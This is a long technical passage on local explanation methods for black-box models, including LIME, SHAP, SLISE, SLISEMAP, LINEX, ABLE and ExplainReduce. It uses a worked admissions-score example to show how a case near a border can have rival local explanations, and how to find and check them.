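The averaged model with s = 0.25 has slopes (0.56, 0.44), which match neither side of the border, since f has slopes (1, 0) on one side and (0, 1) on the other. If applicant B raises either result by 0.15, her score rises by at least 0.10, but the averaged model predicts a rise of 0.08 for the first test and 0.07 for the second. Its prediction is correct if she raises both results by the same amount.

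The least-squares fit also misses her current score. Its output at case B is 1.17 for s = 0.25 and 1.59 for s = 1, while the correct value is 1.05. Both squared errors exceed the tolerance of 0.01 that g₁ and g₂ meet. The fit is still the best linear summary of the neighbourhood as a whole. At s = 0.25 its mean squared error is 0.011, against 0.050 for g₁ and 0.078 for g₂. It reasonably describes the applicants around B, but people tend to read it as an explanation of B's own score.

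Averaging can also produce the wrong sign. *On Locality of Local Explanation Models* (Ghalebikesabi, Ter-Minassian and colleagues, 2021) uses a function that equals 2x₂² when x₁ is positive and −x₂² otherwise. At x₂ = 2, the slope in x₂ is 8 when x₁ is positive and −4 when it is negative. Yet for x₁ between −0.4 and 0, the paper's local linear fit gave x₂ a clearly positive coefficient. The average-slope rule accounts for this, because the average is positive when more than a third of the variants have positive x₁. With s = 1, this happens for x₁ above −0.43, close to the limit the paper reports, although the details of its fit differ.

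### SHAP splits the credit

SHAP compares the case with a baseline. If the baseline is an applicant with average results, (0, 0), there are four coalitions to evaluate for case B:

| Results kept from case B | Input to f | v |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | (0, 0) | 0 |
| First only | (1.05, 0) | 1.05 |
| Second only | (0, 1.00) | 1.00 |
| Both | (1.05, 1.00) | 1.05 |

The two SHAP values are

φ₁ = ½·(1.05 − 0) + ½·(1.05 − 1.00) = 0.55,

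φ₂ = ½·(1.00 − 0) + ½·(1.05 − 1.05) = 0.50.

The first result adds 1.05 on its own and the second adds 1.00, but together they add only 1.05. SHAP divides the overlap of 1.00 equally between them. This is a fair way to assign credit, but it doesn't show that either result alone is almost enough. A weighted sum, 0.524·x₁ + 0.5·x₂, gives applicant B the same score and the same SHAP values. Under that formula she would lose nearly half her score if her second result fell to the average, while under the real one she would lose nothing. The two formulas can be distinguished by their four coalition values, which SHAP has to calculate or estimate anyway.

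With this baseline, the SHAP values are x₁ − x₂/2 and x₂/2 whenever the first result is the higher one and neither is negative. They change without a jump as the lower result overtakes the higher one, so they don't show that there is a border. For case A they are 1.75 and 0.25, so the second test gets some credit even though its result could fall to any level without affecting her score.

The SHAP values also depend on the baseline. If the missing results are drawn from independent standard normal distributions, as for all applicants, the values for case B are 0.26 and 0.22. Their total is smaller because the average score is 0.56 rather than 0, but the split is still nearly even.

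Ghalebikesabi and colleagues propose a local version, Neighbourhood SHAP, which gives more weight to reference cases near the one being explained. If these references are normally distributed around case B with a standard deviation of 0.25, each test gets an attribution of −0.06. B's neighbours score 1.17 on average because each benefits from whichever of her own two results is higher, so B's results now count against her. This may be useful for comparing B with similar applicants, but it doesn't show that either test alone explains her score.

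### What choosing the width can and cannot fix

The coefficients of a local fit depend on the width, and making the width very small doesn't solve this in general. *S-LIME* (Gaudel, Galárraga and colleagues, 2022) used LIME to explain a random forest that classifies wines. At a width of 0.1, all coefficients were zero. Raising the width from the default of 0.75 to 100 changed the order of the features.

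The zeros arise because LIME draws the variants before weighting them. When the width is small, almost all the weight falls on the case itself, leaving nothing to fit a slope to. Gaudel and colleagues draw the variants at distances that match the width, so their coefficients approach the gradient of f, if it has one, as the width shrinks. A random forest's output is constant between jumps, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere and a very narrow fit is again uninformative.

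*GLIME* (Tan, Tian and Li, 2023) describes a similar problem in LIME for images. With an image divided into 20 patches and the default width of 0.25, a variant with one patch missing has a weight of about 10⁻⁷, and one with half the patches missing has a weight of about 10⁻⁷⁰. These weights are so small that LIME's penalty on large coefficients dominates the fit and pushes the coefficients towards zero. GLIME builds the weights into the sampling, so that every variant counts fully. It converges to the same answer as LIME with far fewer samples than LIME needs, and repeated runs agree better. Another version of GLIME samples normal noise around the case, as in the calculation above.

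Better sampling makes the estimate more precise but doesn't change the average being estimated. For case B with s = 0.25, it brings the result closer to 0.56 and 0.44. Tan and colleagues let the user choose the distribution and width, since the user may care about a particular radius. That is sensible if the user has a reason for the radius, such as how much a retake could change a result.

Visani, Bagli and Chesani (2020) automate the choice of neighbourhood width in *OptiLIME*. They found that a wider neighbourhood makes the coefficients more stable but worsens the fit. The user therefore sets a minimum fit, for example an R² of 0.9, and the algorithm searches for the largest width that achieves it. They tested it on a model that uses health records to predict the risk of death. In the local model for a 65-year-old, one more year of age raised the predicted risk by 3.56 points, compared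 with 0.79 for a 49-year-old. The algorithm also chose different widths for these two people.

In the running example, this rule makes two different cases look alike. With normally distributed variants, R² depends only on the ratio of the gap d to the width s, and it reaches 0.9 when s is about 0.69·d. The rule would therefore choose a width of 0.034 for case B and 1.03 for case A. At these widths, both applicants get coefficients of about 0.85 and 0.15, although a second local model fits B well and A very badly. The explanations differ only in their widths, which a typical list of coefficients omits. For a tied applicant, R² is about 0.73 at every width, so no width meets the target.

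Anwar, Griffiths and colleagues argue in *MASALA* that no single width suits all cases, so their method doesn't use one. It divides each feature's range into intervals where the predictions are roughly linear, then fits a linear model to the training points that fall in the same interval as the case for every feature. Where two intervals overlap, the method splits them at the midpoint of the overlap. Repeated runs give identical explanations, but a case near such a split still gets only one explanation. The groups are also rectangular, because the method treats each feature separately, while the border x₁ = x₂ is diagonal. A rectangle that extends more than 0.05 to the left of case B or above it contains points on both sides of the border, so the fit may again average over the two sides.

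Using a single width, even a well-chosen one, gives little indication of a border. Ghalebikesabi and colleagues recommend plotting their SHAP values over a range of widths, and the same plot is useful for linear fits. For case B, the first coefficient starts to fall from 1 towards 0.5 at a width of only a few hundredths, while for case A it stays near 1 until the width is well above 0.5. The plot therefore gives a rough idea of how far away the border is.

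### LINEX keeps the smaller attribution

In *Locally Invariant Explanations*, Dhurandhar, Ahuja and colleagues (2022) show that LIME's attributions depend on its width near a decision boundary. In their synthetic example, one class forms a band between two areas of the other class, and only one of the two features matters. They used LIME to explain three points, each with widths of 1 and 2. The attributions hardly changed for a point well inside a class, but the relevant feature's attribution changed considerably for two points near the boundaries. LIME identified the right feature every time, so the example is evidence that the size of an attribution is unreliable near a boundary, not that two explanations can identify different features.

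Their own method, LINEX, steadies the attributions by comparing two neighbourhoods of the same case. Each neighbourhood contributes a part of every coefficient, and the final coefficient is the sum of the two parts. The algorithm alternately adjusts each part to improve the fit in its own neighbourhood, within a fixed limit. If the neighbourhoods favour different coefficients, the parts move in opposite directions until at least one reaches the limit. Dhurandhar and colleagues prove, for independently sampled features and a loose enough penalty, what the outcome is:

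- If the separate fits give a feature coefficients with the same sign, LINEX returns the one closer to zero.
- If the signs differ, LINEX returns zero.

In one example from the LINEX paper, the first feature's coefficient was −0.033 in one neighbourhood and 0.084 in the other. A single fit to all the data gave 0.029, and LINEX gave 0. The paper presents this caution as desirable for people who want to act on an explanation, because an action that helps in one neighbourhood may do harm in the other.

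LINEX gives much more stable explanations than LIME. On the iris flower data, the average difference between the explanations of neighbouring flowers was 0.319 with LIME and 0.044 with LINEX, and LINEX fit the flowers themselves about as well. But choosing the smaller value for each feature separately can produce a model that fits neither neighbourhood. For an applicant whose first result is 0.5 higher than her second, the fits with widths of 0.25 and 1 have coefficients of (0.92, 0.08) and (0.64, 0.36), so the rule selects (0.64, 0.08). If both results rise by 1, her score rises by 1, but this model predicts a rise of only 0.72.

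The rule is least helpful if the two neighbourhoods lie on opposite sides of the border. The separate fits are then (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the smaller value is zero for both features. The applicant would conclude that neither test matters, when either one explains her score. LINEX usually draws both neighbourhoods from the same set of variants, so this separation is unlikely, but the example shows that the rule errs by giving features too little weight.

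Dhurandhar and colleagues report a related weakness in LINEX. They picked six images of clothing that appeared to be near a class boundary and blanked out the 15% of pixels that each method rated most important. Blanking out the pixels chosen by MeLIME, a version of LIME that uses more realistic variants, changed the predicted class, for instance from sneaker to sandal, but blanking out LINEX's pixels did not. Over a larger set of images, LINEX's pixels affected the classifier's predictions more than MeLIME's, so they regard these failures as rare. However, the failures occurred on images that appeared to be near a boundary, where the classifier is most sensitive.

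### Sampling at the decision boundary

Khadka, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *ABLE*, take the opposite approach and concentrate the sample where the predicted class changes. ABLE has three steps:

1. Draw points close to the case.
2. Move each point by a small amount, chosen to change its predicted class, and then move the result back just far enough to restore the original class. This gives a pair of points on opposite sides of the decision boundary.
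3. Fit a logistic model to all the pairs.

Four versions of ABLE were tested on 18 neural networks trained on tabular data. The best version had an average R² of 0.906, compared with 0.502 for LIME and GLIME. However, each method's R² was measured on points from its own kind of neighbourhood, so part of the difference may reflect an easier test. LIME did better in one comparison, with an R² of 0.946 against at most 0.874 for ABLE. ABLE's advantage in stability was smaller. On a scale where 1 means that a slightly altered case has the same five top features, the ABLE versions averaged 0.901 to 0.932 and GLIME averaged 0.903.

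ABLE corrects a weakness of LIME, whose samples may all fall in one class if the case is far from the decision boundary. However, ABLE needs a classifier, and it finds the decision boundary rather than the border between local models. If the programme again admits everyone with a score of at least 1, the refused applicants occupy the area where both results are below 1, which has a corner at (1, 1). For case A, the nearest part of the boundary is the edge where the first result equals 1, so the pairs correctly single out the first test.

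For case B, the nearest point on the boundary is the corner itself. Some of the points around B lead to the edge where the first test decides and others to the edge where the second does, so a single logistic model can only fit a compromise between the two edges. An applicant with results of (3, 3) has the same problem even though she is far from the boundary, because all the points around her lead to the corner. By symmetry, the fitted boundary there is roughly x₁ + x₂ = 2. It correctly implies that lowering both results would eventually lead to a refusal, but it also implies that the programme would refuse an applicant with results of (3, −2), who easily gets in with a score of 3.

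### Continuity and advice can conflict

All these repairs aim at explanations that are steadier, more accurate or both, and one might hope that a better method could avoid the compromises. Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2022), in *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust*, prove that for some models no method can. They consider two requirements for an attribution φ(x), which here is any list with one number per feature:

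- *Continuity*: a small change in the case leads to a small change in φ(x).
- *Recourse*: if a person can reach a satisfactory outcome by changing her features within her means, φ(x) points towards such a change.

Under the second requirement, φ(x) may point towards any change that would work, and its length doesn't matter. If no change would work, φ(x) may be anything. The theorem assumes that a person's benefit depends only on the outputs of f before and after the change, and that some possible change of output would satisfy someone who isn't satisfied already. Under these assumptions, for any distance that people can move, there is a continuous f for which no attribution meets both requirements.

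A version of the proof needs only one variable, x. Let f(x) = |x − 1| − 1, and suppose the programme admits an applicant if f(x) is at least 0, so it refuses everyone whose x is strictly between 0 and 2. Each applicant can change x by at most 1.2.

The applicant at 0.5 can reach 0, which is 0.5 away, but not 2, which is 1.5 away, so her attribution must point left, which makes it negative. The applicant at 1.5 can reach only 2, so hers must be positive. By the intermediate value theorem, a continuous function that is negative at 0.5 and positive at 1.5 is zero somewhere in between. An applicant at that point can still get in, because every refused applicant is at most 1 away from admission, but a zero attribution doesn't give her a direction to move in. This violates the recourse requirement, so no continuous attribution can meet that requirement for every applicant.

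The zero must lie between 0.8 and 1.2, where an applicant can get in by moving either way. A continuous explanation fails because she has two good options. If applicants could move by only 0.9, nobody would have two options, and the attribution x − 1 would meet both requirements. If they could move by 2 or more, "go left" would be valid advice for every refused applicant. The conflict exists only when the distance they can move is at least 1 but less than 2.

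The methods described above fail in different ways on this example. The gradient is −1 to the left of 1 and +1 to the right. It gives correct advice to every refused applicant except the one at 1, where it has no value, but it jumps there. A linear fit to normal variants has the slope

2·Φ((x − 1) / s) − 1,

which is continuous and is zero at x = 1. Strictly speaking, it fails only that one applicant. In practice it may also mislead those near her. With s = 0.5 the slope at 1.1 is only 0.16, and a reader could easily conclude that the feature hardly matters.

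Fokkema and colleagues saw the same failure in an experiment with profile pictures. Their classifier accepts a picture if the squared difference in brightness between person and background is large enough. For one rejected picture, the gradient methods gave every pixel an attribution of zero, SHAP gave them all a tiny negative value, and one version of LIME gave them all a large positive one. None of these would help get the picture accepted, because changing all pixels equally leaves the contrast the same. Making the background darker would have worked, and so would making it lighter, since the zero gradient implies that person and background were equally bright on average.

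The conflict also arises with the two tests if each applicant can retake only one of them and improve it by at most 0.3. An applicant with results of (0.9, 0.5) must retake the first test, and one with (0.5, 0.9) must retake the second. Halfway between them, at (0.7, 0.7), either retake is just enough. An attribution that gives weight to only one test at a time cannot change continuously from the first to the second without passing through (0, 0), even though every applicant along the way could still succeed by retaking one test.

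### Which requirement to give up

Fokkema and colleagues think that recourse should take priority when an explanation is meant to help people change a decision. This seems right for the refused applicants. If either of two changes would get an applicant accepted, an attribution that points to one of them is better for her than a continuous attribution that is zero, even if the first sometimes changes abruptly between similar applicants.

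There are also arguments for continuity. Dhurandhar and colleagues point out that it makes little sense to advise one loan applicant to raise her salary and an almost identical one to lower hers. But in the example on the line, people at 0.5 and 1.5 must get opposite advice, so anyone who gives each person only one piece of advice has to switch somewhere between them. The exact switching point is arbitrary, since anywhere between 0.8 and 1.2 will do.

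Recourse may also be the wrong priority for a system as a whole. *The Risks of Recourse in Binary Classification* (Fokkema, Garreau and van Erven, 2024) shows that offering recourse can be harmful at the system level and concludes that it isn't reliably beneficial. This is a reason to ask whether a programme should encourage people to change their results at all, but it doesn't make a zero attribution more useful to a person who wants to know her options.

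For a classifier with a preferred class, the points with more than one nearest way to reach that class have zero volume, so one could accept jumps in the explanation as rare. Fokkema and colleagues warn that this understates the problem, because everyone near such a point has neighbours with very different explanations. The same is true of applicants at or near a tie.

The conflict disappears for some simple models. Suppose the only aim is to reach a preferred class and any feature can change. If the set of accepted inputs is convex, meaning that it contains the whole straight line between any two of its points, then the direction to the nearest accepted input is continuous and provides recourse. A programme that required both results to be at least 1 would have a convex accepted set. The programme in the running example does not, because it accepts (1, 0) and (0, 1) but refuses (0.5, 0.5),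 which lies halfway between them.

The remaining option is to allow an explanation to contain more than one attribution. Fokkema and colleagues suggest, as a preliminary idea, returning the set of all directions that provide recourse. On the line, the set would be "left" for refused applicants below 0.8, "left or right" from 0.8 to 1.2, and "right" above that. The set still changes abruptly at 0.8 and 1.2, so it isn't continuous in the strictest sense for sets. But each change only adds or removes one option, and applicants who are close together always share at least one. The applicant at 1 would get both directions instead of a zero or an arbitrary choice.

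## How to find every local model that fits a case

Methods that return one local model per case can still help an analyst find both of applicant B's explanations, because a local model made for one applicant often fits others too. The analyst can collect the local models of many applicants and test each one on B.

### The procedure

1. Build a *pool* of local models, for instance by explaining several hundred cases and keeping every result.
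2. Compute the loss of every model on every case. The entry for model i and case j is ℓ(gᵢ(xⱼ), f(xⱼ)), for instance the squared error.
3. Set a tolerance.
4. For the case in question, list all models whose loss is within the tolerance. This list is the *applicable set*.
5. Try each listed model on the case's neighbours, and remove any that fit the case only by accident.
6. Group the rest. Two models are *redundant* if their coefficients nearly agree, and *rival* if they support different readings of the case.

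The applicable set is complete only for the pool of models it was drawn from. A search over all linear models that fit the case would return mostly absurd ones.

Suppose the pool for the graduate programme contains four local models:

- g₁ = x₁ and g₂ = x₂, as before.
- g₃ = 0.04 + 0.95·x₁ + 0.05·x₂. A linear fit with a width of 0.25 gives this model for an applicant whose first result is 0.58 higher than her second.
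- g₄ = 0.56 + 0.5·x₁ + 0.5·x₂, the best single linear model for all applicants together.

Case C is a new applicant with results of 0.3 and 1.4, so her score is 1.4. The table shows the squared errors and the applicable sets at a tolerance of 0.01.

| | Case A (2.0, 0.5) | Case B (1.05, 1.00) | Case C (0.3, 1.4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| g₁ | 0 | 0 | 1.21 |
| g₂ | 2.25 | 0.0025 | 0 |
| g₃ | 0.0012 | 0.0014 | 1.01 |
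| g₄ | 0.036 | 0.286 | 0.0001 |
| Applicable set | g₁, g₃ | g₁, g₂, g₃ | g₂, g₄ |

In step 5, we make four neighbours for each applicant by raising or lowering one of her results by 0.3. Both of A's models fit all four of her neighbours. Each of B's three models fits two of her neighbours. For C, g₂ fits all four neighbours and g₄ fits none. The global model g₄ scores applicants too high when their results are close together and too low when they are far apart. It happens to be right when the results are 1.12 apart, and it fits C because hers are 1.1 apart.

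That leaves A with g₁ and g₃, which are redundant with each other and so count as one explanation. B has both of these and their rival, g₂. C has only g₂. The applicable sets for A, B and C had two, three and two members, but the applicants have one, two and one explanations.

### Where the pool comes from

SLISEMAP fits one local model per case, which produces a pool of models. Its running time grows with the square of the number of cases, but its developers found that for most of their datasets, local models fitted to a couple of hundred cases fitted new cases about as well as the cases they were fitted to. A sample of that size can still miss a small group. If 100 of 30,000 applicants need a separate local model, a random sample of 300 will contain about one of them on average.

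Running LIME and SHAP on many cases can also supply a pool, although not all their explanations transfer well to other cases. Björklund, Henelius and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining any black box model using real data*, counted how many other cases each explanation fits to within 0.1. LIME often recodes a numerical feature by which quarter of the data its value falls in. Methods with this kind of recoding generally fitted fewer cases because the recoding is specific to the case being explained, so it is better to turn it off when building a pool.

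SHAP explanations always reproduce the prediction for their own case, so a perfect fit there is no evidence in their favour. The weighted sum that matches applicant B's SHAP values, 0.524·x₁ + 0.5·x₂, is off by more than 0.1 for three of her four neighbours. Amoukou and Brunel (2025) found in *Regional Explanations* that neither LIME nor local Shapley values can reliably detect the locally important features, even with exact computation and independent features. A pool built with these methods may therefore contain false rivals, which give weight to a feature that f ignores near the case. Changing that feature and running f again will usually expose them.

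The third option is to refit the same method to the same case with different samples, widths or penalties. This finds only the models that the method tends to produce. For B, a linear fit to normal variants always gives the first test more weight, so it never returns g₂ except through sampling noise. Using local models from other applicants solves this, because g₂ is the obvious model for someone whose second result is clearly higher.

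SLISE, the method that Björklund, Henelius and colleagues present in the same paper, is a better candidate for refitting because it doesn't average over the two sides. It looks for the linear model that passes exactly through the case and fits as many real cases as possible to within an error ε. Leaving out penalties on the coefficients, it minimises

Loss = Σ (rᵢ² / n − ε²), summed over the cases with |rᵢ| ≤ ε,

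where rᵢ is the error on case i and n is the number of cases. Every case within the tolerance earns a reward of ε², while the squared errors of all those cases together can never cost more than ε². Fitting one more case is therefore worth at least as much as fitting the others perfectly, and cases outside the tolerance have no influence at all.

With ε = 0.1, two very different models are candidates for applicant B. g₁ fits 53% of all applicants, and x₂ + 0.05, which is g₂ shifted to pass through her score, fits 54%. A compromise with equal weights fits only 14%. SLISE would return something close to one of the first two, and which one would depend on the sample. The analyst can then remove the applicants that the returned model fits and run SLISE again on the rest, still requiring the model to pass through B's score. In this example, the second run finds the other model.

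### Real cases or artificial ones

Pools also differ because some methods learn from real cases and others from artificial variants. Björklund, Henelius and colleagues illustrate this with a dataset in which the second feature is always close to −1 or +1. Two classifiers separate the classes equally well but have different decision boundaries in the empty space between the two bands. Explanations based on the real points would be the same for both classifiers. If the sample includes points from the empty space, one classifier seems to rely mainly on the second feature in the upper band, and the other in the lower band.

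These explanations accurately describe the classifiers, but Björklund and colleagues question how relevant they are to a user who will never see such inputs. They give an example from particle physics, where randomly changing the measurements of a particle jet can produce a jet that violates the conservation of energy. The training data contains no jets like that, so a classifier's output for them means little.

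The argument is weaker for the applicants. An applicant with two similar results could retake one test and get a combination that no one in the data has, and she would want to know her new score. Artificial cases can also distinguish g₁ from g₂ when each person's two results in the data are identical. A sensible compromise is to build the pool from real cases and then test the models in it on changes that could happen.

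The choice of real cases also affects the explanation. In another example, Björklund and colleagues used SLISE to explain why a neural network recognised a handwritten 2. When they restricted the data to 2s and 3s, the explanation put less weight on the left of the image, where both digits have little ink, and more on the areas where they differ. The first explanation is about what makes the digit a 2 and the second is about what makes it a 2 rather than a 3, so they are not rivals in the sense used here and belong in separate pools.

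### Setting the tolerance

SLISEMAP's developers fit one global model to all the data and set the tolerance at the 30% quantile of its losses. In the running example, with independent, normally distributed results, this gives a tolerance of about 0.034, which allows an error of up to about 0.18. Both g₁ and g₂ then fit about 10% of applicants, compared with 5.6% at a tolerance of 0.01.

The rule is convenient because it needs no knowledge of the subject. But it was made for comparing methods across datasets, and when it is applied to single cases, the global model automatically fits 30% of them. The tolerance also depends on how large the global model's errors are, so the rule can reject local models whose errors are too small to matter if f is nearly linear, and accept poor ones if f is very irregular.

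Seppäläinen and colleagues also use the 30th percentile, but of the black-box model's errors on its training data. This ties the tolerance to the accuracy of f, which makes some sense, since there is little point in matching a prediction more closely than the prediction matches the truth. They report similar results for any percentile between the 10th and the 50th, but those results are averages over many cases. For a single case near the threshold, a small change in the tolerance can add or remove an explanation.

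*Variable Importance Clouds* (2019), which deals with whole datasets, counts a model as good if its loss is within a given factor of a benchmark model's loss. This rule doesn't carry over to a single case. The best model for applicant B has a loss of zero, and any multiple of zero is zero, so the rule would exclude g₂ however small its error. Accepting models whose loss is within a fixed margin of the best loss avoids the problem.

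The best tolerance is the smallest error that matters in use. Björklund and colleagues recommend this for SLISE, although in their experiments they chose the tolerance, ε, so that the model covered about half the data. If the programme regards applicants whose scores differ by less than 0.1 as equally good, a natural limit for the squared error is 0.1², or 0.01.

When there is no such standard, the analyst can sort the models by their loss on the case and note the tolerance at which each one enters the applicable set. For B, g₂ enters at 0.0025. For A, the global model enters at 0.036 and g₂ only at 2.25. These figures give more information than a count at one tolerance, and a reader with a different standard can still use them.

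### Checking the neighbours

Models borrowed from other cases need to be checked because most explanation methods don't define how far their results apply. *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations* (2022) points out that the region in which a local linear model is accurate is sometimes unspecified, which makes it unclear whether the model applies to another case.

Researchers often measure stability by the average loss on the nearest neighbours. Björklund and colleagues use one neighbour, and Seppäläinen and colleagues use five. An average is the wrong test for a case near a border. Over B's four neighbours, the mean squared error is 0.031 for g₁, 0.061 for g₂ and 0.020 for g₃. All three are above 0.01, so this test would leave B with no explanation, even though g₁ and g₂ are each exact on one side of the border.

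If the neighbourhood is wide enough, a better method is to count the neighbours that a model fits. The table gives the share of neighbours within the tolerance of 0.01 when they are normally distributed around the case.

| Model and case | Width 0.25 | Width 0.5 | Width 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| g₁ for case B | 66% | 58% | 54% |
| g₂ for case B | 56% | 53% | 51% |
| g₄ for case C | 43% | 22% | 15% |

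At the smallest width, the accidental fit, g₄, doesn't look much worse than the genuine ones, g₁ and g₂. As the neighbourhood grows, the share of neighbours that g₄ fits keeps falling, while the shares for g₁ and g₂ level off at about half, because each is right on its own side of the border. The trend is therefore more useful than any single cut-off. Requiring a model to fit half the neighbours would also be too strict where more than two models meet. For example, an applicant with the same result on three tests has three good explanations, and each fits only about a third of the people around her.

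With many features and few data points, the nearest real neighbours may be too far away for this check. The analyst then needs artificial neighbours, which carry the risks described above.

### Redundant or rival

The simplest way to group the remaining models is by the distance between their coefficients, with all features on the same scale. In the example, g₁ and g₃ are 0.07 apart and g₁ and g₂ are 1.41 apart, so any reasonable threshold gives the same two groups. A large pool may have no clear gap between groups. For example, models with weights of (1, 0), (0.9, 0.1), (0.8, 0.2) and so on form a chain from g₁ to g₂. Comparing each model with the nearest member of a group would put the whole chain in one group, so it is safer to compare it with the group's best-fitting member.

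The distance between two local models is only a proxy for whether they answer the reader's question differently. Björklund and colleagues explain a random forest's prediction of a car's fuel efficiency and note that weight and engine displacement are correlated. With such features, the penalty that keeps an explanation short tends to put most of the coefficient on one of them. Two local models for the same car could therefore rely on different features, one on weight and the other on displacement. The difference matters to an engineer who could make the car lighter without changing the engine, but someone choosing between existing cars might treat the models as much the same, since heavy cars usually have big engines. The analyst therefore has to decide which question the explanation should answer, such as which feature matters most or what change would improve the outcome, and then check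 whether the models lead to different answers.

Competing explanations are easier to spot when they consist of rules. CFIRE combines many local explanations into a small set of rules, but rules for different classes may apply to the same case. *Improving Compactness and Reducing Ambiguity of CFIRE Rule-Based Explanations* (Müller, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem. Such a conflict is visible in the predictions, whereas competing linear models agree on the prediction and differ only in their coefficients, so someone has to compare the coefficients to find the disagreement.

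### The Boston housing cases

SLISEMAP's developers looked for alternative explanations in 506 records about housing in the Boston area in 1970. They drew the same map of local models once for each of seven selected records, colouring each model by how well it fitted that record. For some records, only models in their own part of the map fitted well, while for others, models in distant parts did too.

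The distant models had different coefficients, and when the developers grouped the local models by coefficients, the groups matched the clusters on the map. In most clusters, more rooms raised the predicted house price, but in one they lowered it. That cluster represented industrial areas with high property taxes, where the developers suggest that large homes are less desirable. A record that fitted both kinds of model would have two explanations, one in which an extra room raises the predicted price and one in which it lowers it.

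The experiment shows that several neighbourhoods can fit a real case, but not how often this happens, because the developers picked the seven records and gave no count for the whole dataset. The colours show the fit only at the selected record. Since local models have to cross somewhere, some of the distant fits may be accidents like g₄, and a check on the neighbours would have removed them.

Anyone can repeat this kind of search with the slisemap library for Python. According to its readme, listed on the software index Ecosyste.ms, three commands set up the problem, fit the local models and plot the map with five clusters. Another command shows where a new case would go on the map and which local model it would get, and can also highlight alternative locations for a case already on the map. The analyst still has to compare the coefficients at those locations. A faster variant, SLIPMAP, fits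 a fixed number of local models, usually far fewer than there are cases, so the pool is smaller and contains fewer copies.

### ExplainReduce: a few models for most cases

A pool of 500 local models is too large to read. ExplainReduce, the method of Seppäläinen and colleagues, selects a small number k of them that together describe most of the data. It starts from the same table of losses as the procedure above and offers three objectives:

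- *Maximum coverage*: maximise the share of cases for which at least one selected model is within the tolerance.
- *Minimum loss*: minimise the average loss when each case uses the selected model that fits it best.
- *Balanced*: maximise a weighted sum of the coverage and the relative reduction in loss, by default with equal weights.

Trying every combination would take far too long (there are about 255 billion ways to choose five models from 500). ExplainReduce therefore uses a greedy algorithm, which repeatedly adds the model that brings the largest improvement. For coverage, this always achieves at least

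1 − ((k − 1) / k)^k

of the best possible result. The reason is that the k models of the best selection jointly cover everything that the best selection covers. Whatever the greedy selection still lacks compared with that total, at least one of those k models can supply 1/k of it. Each step thus closes at least 1/k of the remaining gap. For five models the guarantee is 67%, and it never drops below about 63%, however large k is.

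For the loss, the 63% is a share of the achievable reduction. If the loss starts at 1.0 and the best selection would lower it to 0.1, greedy selection is only guaranteed to lower it to 0.43, more than four times the optimum. Greedy selection usually does much better. Seppäläinen and colleagues compared greedy and exact selections of five models from 100 LIME explanations on four datasets. On average, the greedy coverage was 97% to 99% of the optimum. For gas turbine data, the greedy loss was about twice the optimum on the training set, but only 1.2 times the optimum on new data.

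The main result comes from twelve datasets, including air quality, molecules, spam and customer records. In most of them, about five local models reproduced the black-box model's output on new data as well as the full set of 500, or better. In the first version of the paper, a random selection did almost as well on the datasets shown, although the optimised selections were consistently better. This strongly suggests that most of the 500 models are near-copies.

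But a selection that is good for the dataset can be bad for one case. Even the best five models in the comparison with LIME left 13% to 20% of cases uncovered on average. A case also counts as covered as soon as one model fits it, so the objectives don't reward keeping other models that fit it. In the example with four models, {g₁, g₂} covers all three applicants, but so does {g₁, g₄}. The second selection would leave out one of B's two explanations and give C the accidental one. With thousands of applicants, g₂ would easily beat g₄, but an alternative that matters to only a few cases could still be left out. ExplainReduce is therefore best for an overview, and the search for a single case's alternatives should use the full pool.

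The first version of the paper, from 2025, explained the large number of local models by emphasising that explanations are unstable, so a slightly different run might produce a different one. The revised version emphasises redundancy, because similar cases get similar local models and most cases fit any of the neighbouring models almost equally well.

A few models are enough for an overview of the data, whether the local models that fit a case are similar or different, but for a single case the distinction matters a great deal. If 40 local models fit an applicant because they are all copies of g₁, she will learn the same thing from any of them. If 20 resemble g₁ and 20 resemble g₂, whichever one she gets will leave out half of what she should know. The procedure needs its last step because the count is 40 in both situations. The revised version cites the Boston experiment as evidence of redundancy,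 but that experiment found both similar neighbouring models and records that also fitted quite different models elsewhere.

### ℓ-MCR: all good models near a case

A pool of fitted models can always miss a rival that nobody fitted. *Feature Importance via Sets of Locally Performant Linear Models* (Tohidian, Hill and colleagues, 2026) avoids this with ℓ-MCR, which considers all near-optimal linear models in a neighbourhood of the case. ℓ-MCR builds on model class reliance, which *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (2018) introduced. Model class reliance is the range from the lowest to the highest reliance on a feature among all well-performing models of a given type. A model's reliance on a feature is how much its loss grows when random values replace that feature.

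We can consider all good models because each one has to fit a whole neighbourhood, which limits its coefficients. For applicant A, any linear model that stays within 0.1 of the true score up to a distance of 1 must give the first test a coefficient between 0.9 and 1.1, and the second a coefficient between −0.1 and 0.1. Even a large pool of models could not establish this, because an exception might exist outside the pool.

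Choosing a neighbourhood is harder for applicant B. ℓ-MCR looks for a region where the behaviour of the model or the data is stable, and Tohidian and colleagues prove that it can detect such regions consistently. In their experiments, it found local patterns of importance that global methods missed. Near a border, though, a stable region may well lie on only one side. If the region for B contained only applicants with a higher first result, all good models there would resemble g₁, and the second test would again seem irrelevant. Running the method on a few applicants just across the border as well would be worthwhile.

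A separate range for each feature also hides how the coefficients depend on each other. Across B's applicable set, each test's coefficient ranges from 0 to 1, but when one is low, the other is high. The ranges alone don't rule out a model in which neither test matters or one in which both matter fully, though the set contains no such model. *Variable Importance Clouds* keeps this information by recording each good model's reliance on all features together. For a single case with two or three groups of models, a list of one model per group also shows the dependence and is easier to read.

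## How to tell what makes a case's explanation vary

If an analyst explains applicant B's score twice and gets two different answers, the cause may be B's two local models. It may also be that the method drew a different random sample, a colleague changed a setting or used another method, or the programme retrained its scoring model. The analyst can find out by changing one of these factors and holding the rest fixed.

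| Possible cause | What to change | Sign of this cause |
|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | The explanation method's random seed | The spread between runs shrinks as the sample grows |
| Settings or reference data | One setting, with the same seeds | A repeatable shift that more samples do not remove |
| Another method | The method, for the same model and case | Each method agrees with itself on reruns but not with the other |
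| Retraining | The trained model, with the explanation method fixed | The two black-box models respond differently to the same inputs |
| The case lies between local models | The local model, with everything else fixed | Different local models fit the case and many of its neighbours |

It makes sense to check random sampling first, because the analyst needs to know how large the noise is before interpreting any other difference. The last cause is unusual because it can be present without producing any variation. For example, the gradient for applicant B is (1, 0) every time it is computed, but she still has two explanations.

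### Random sampling

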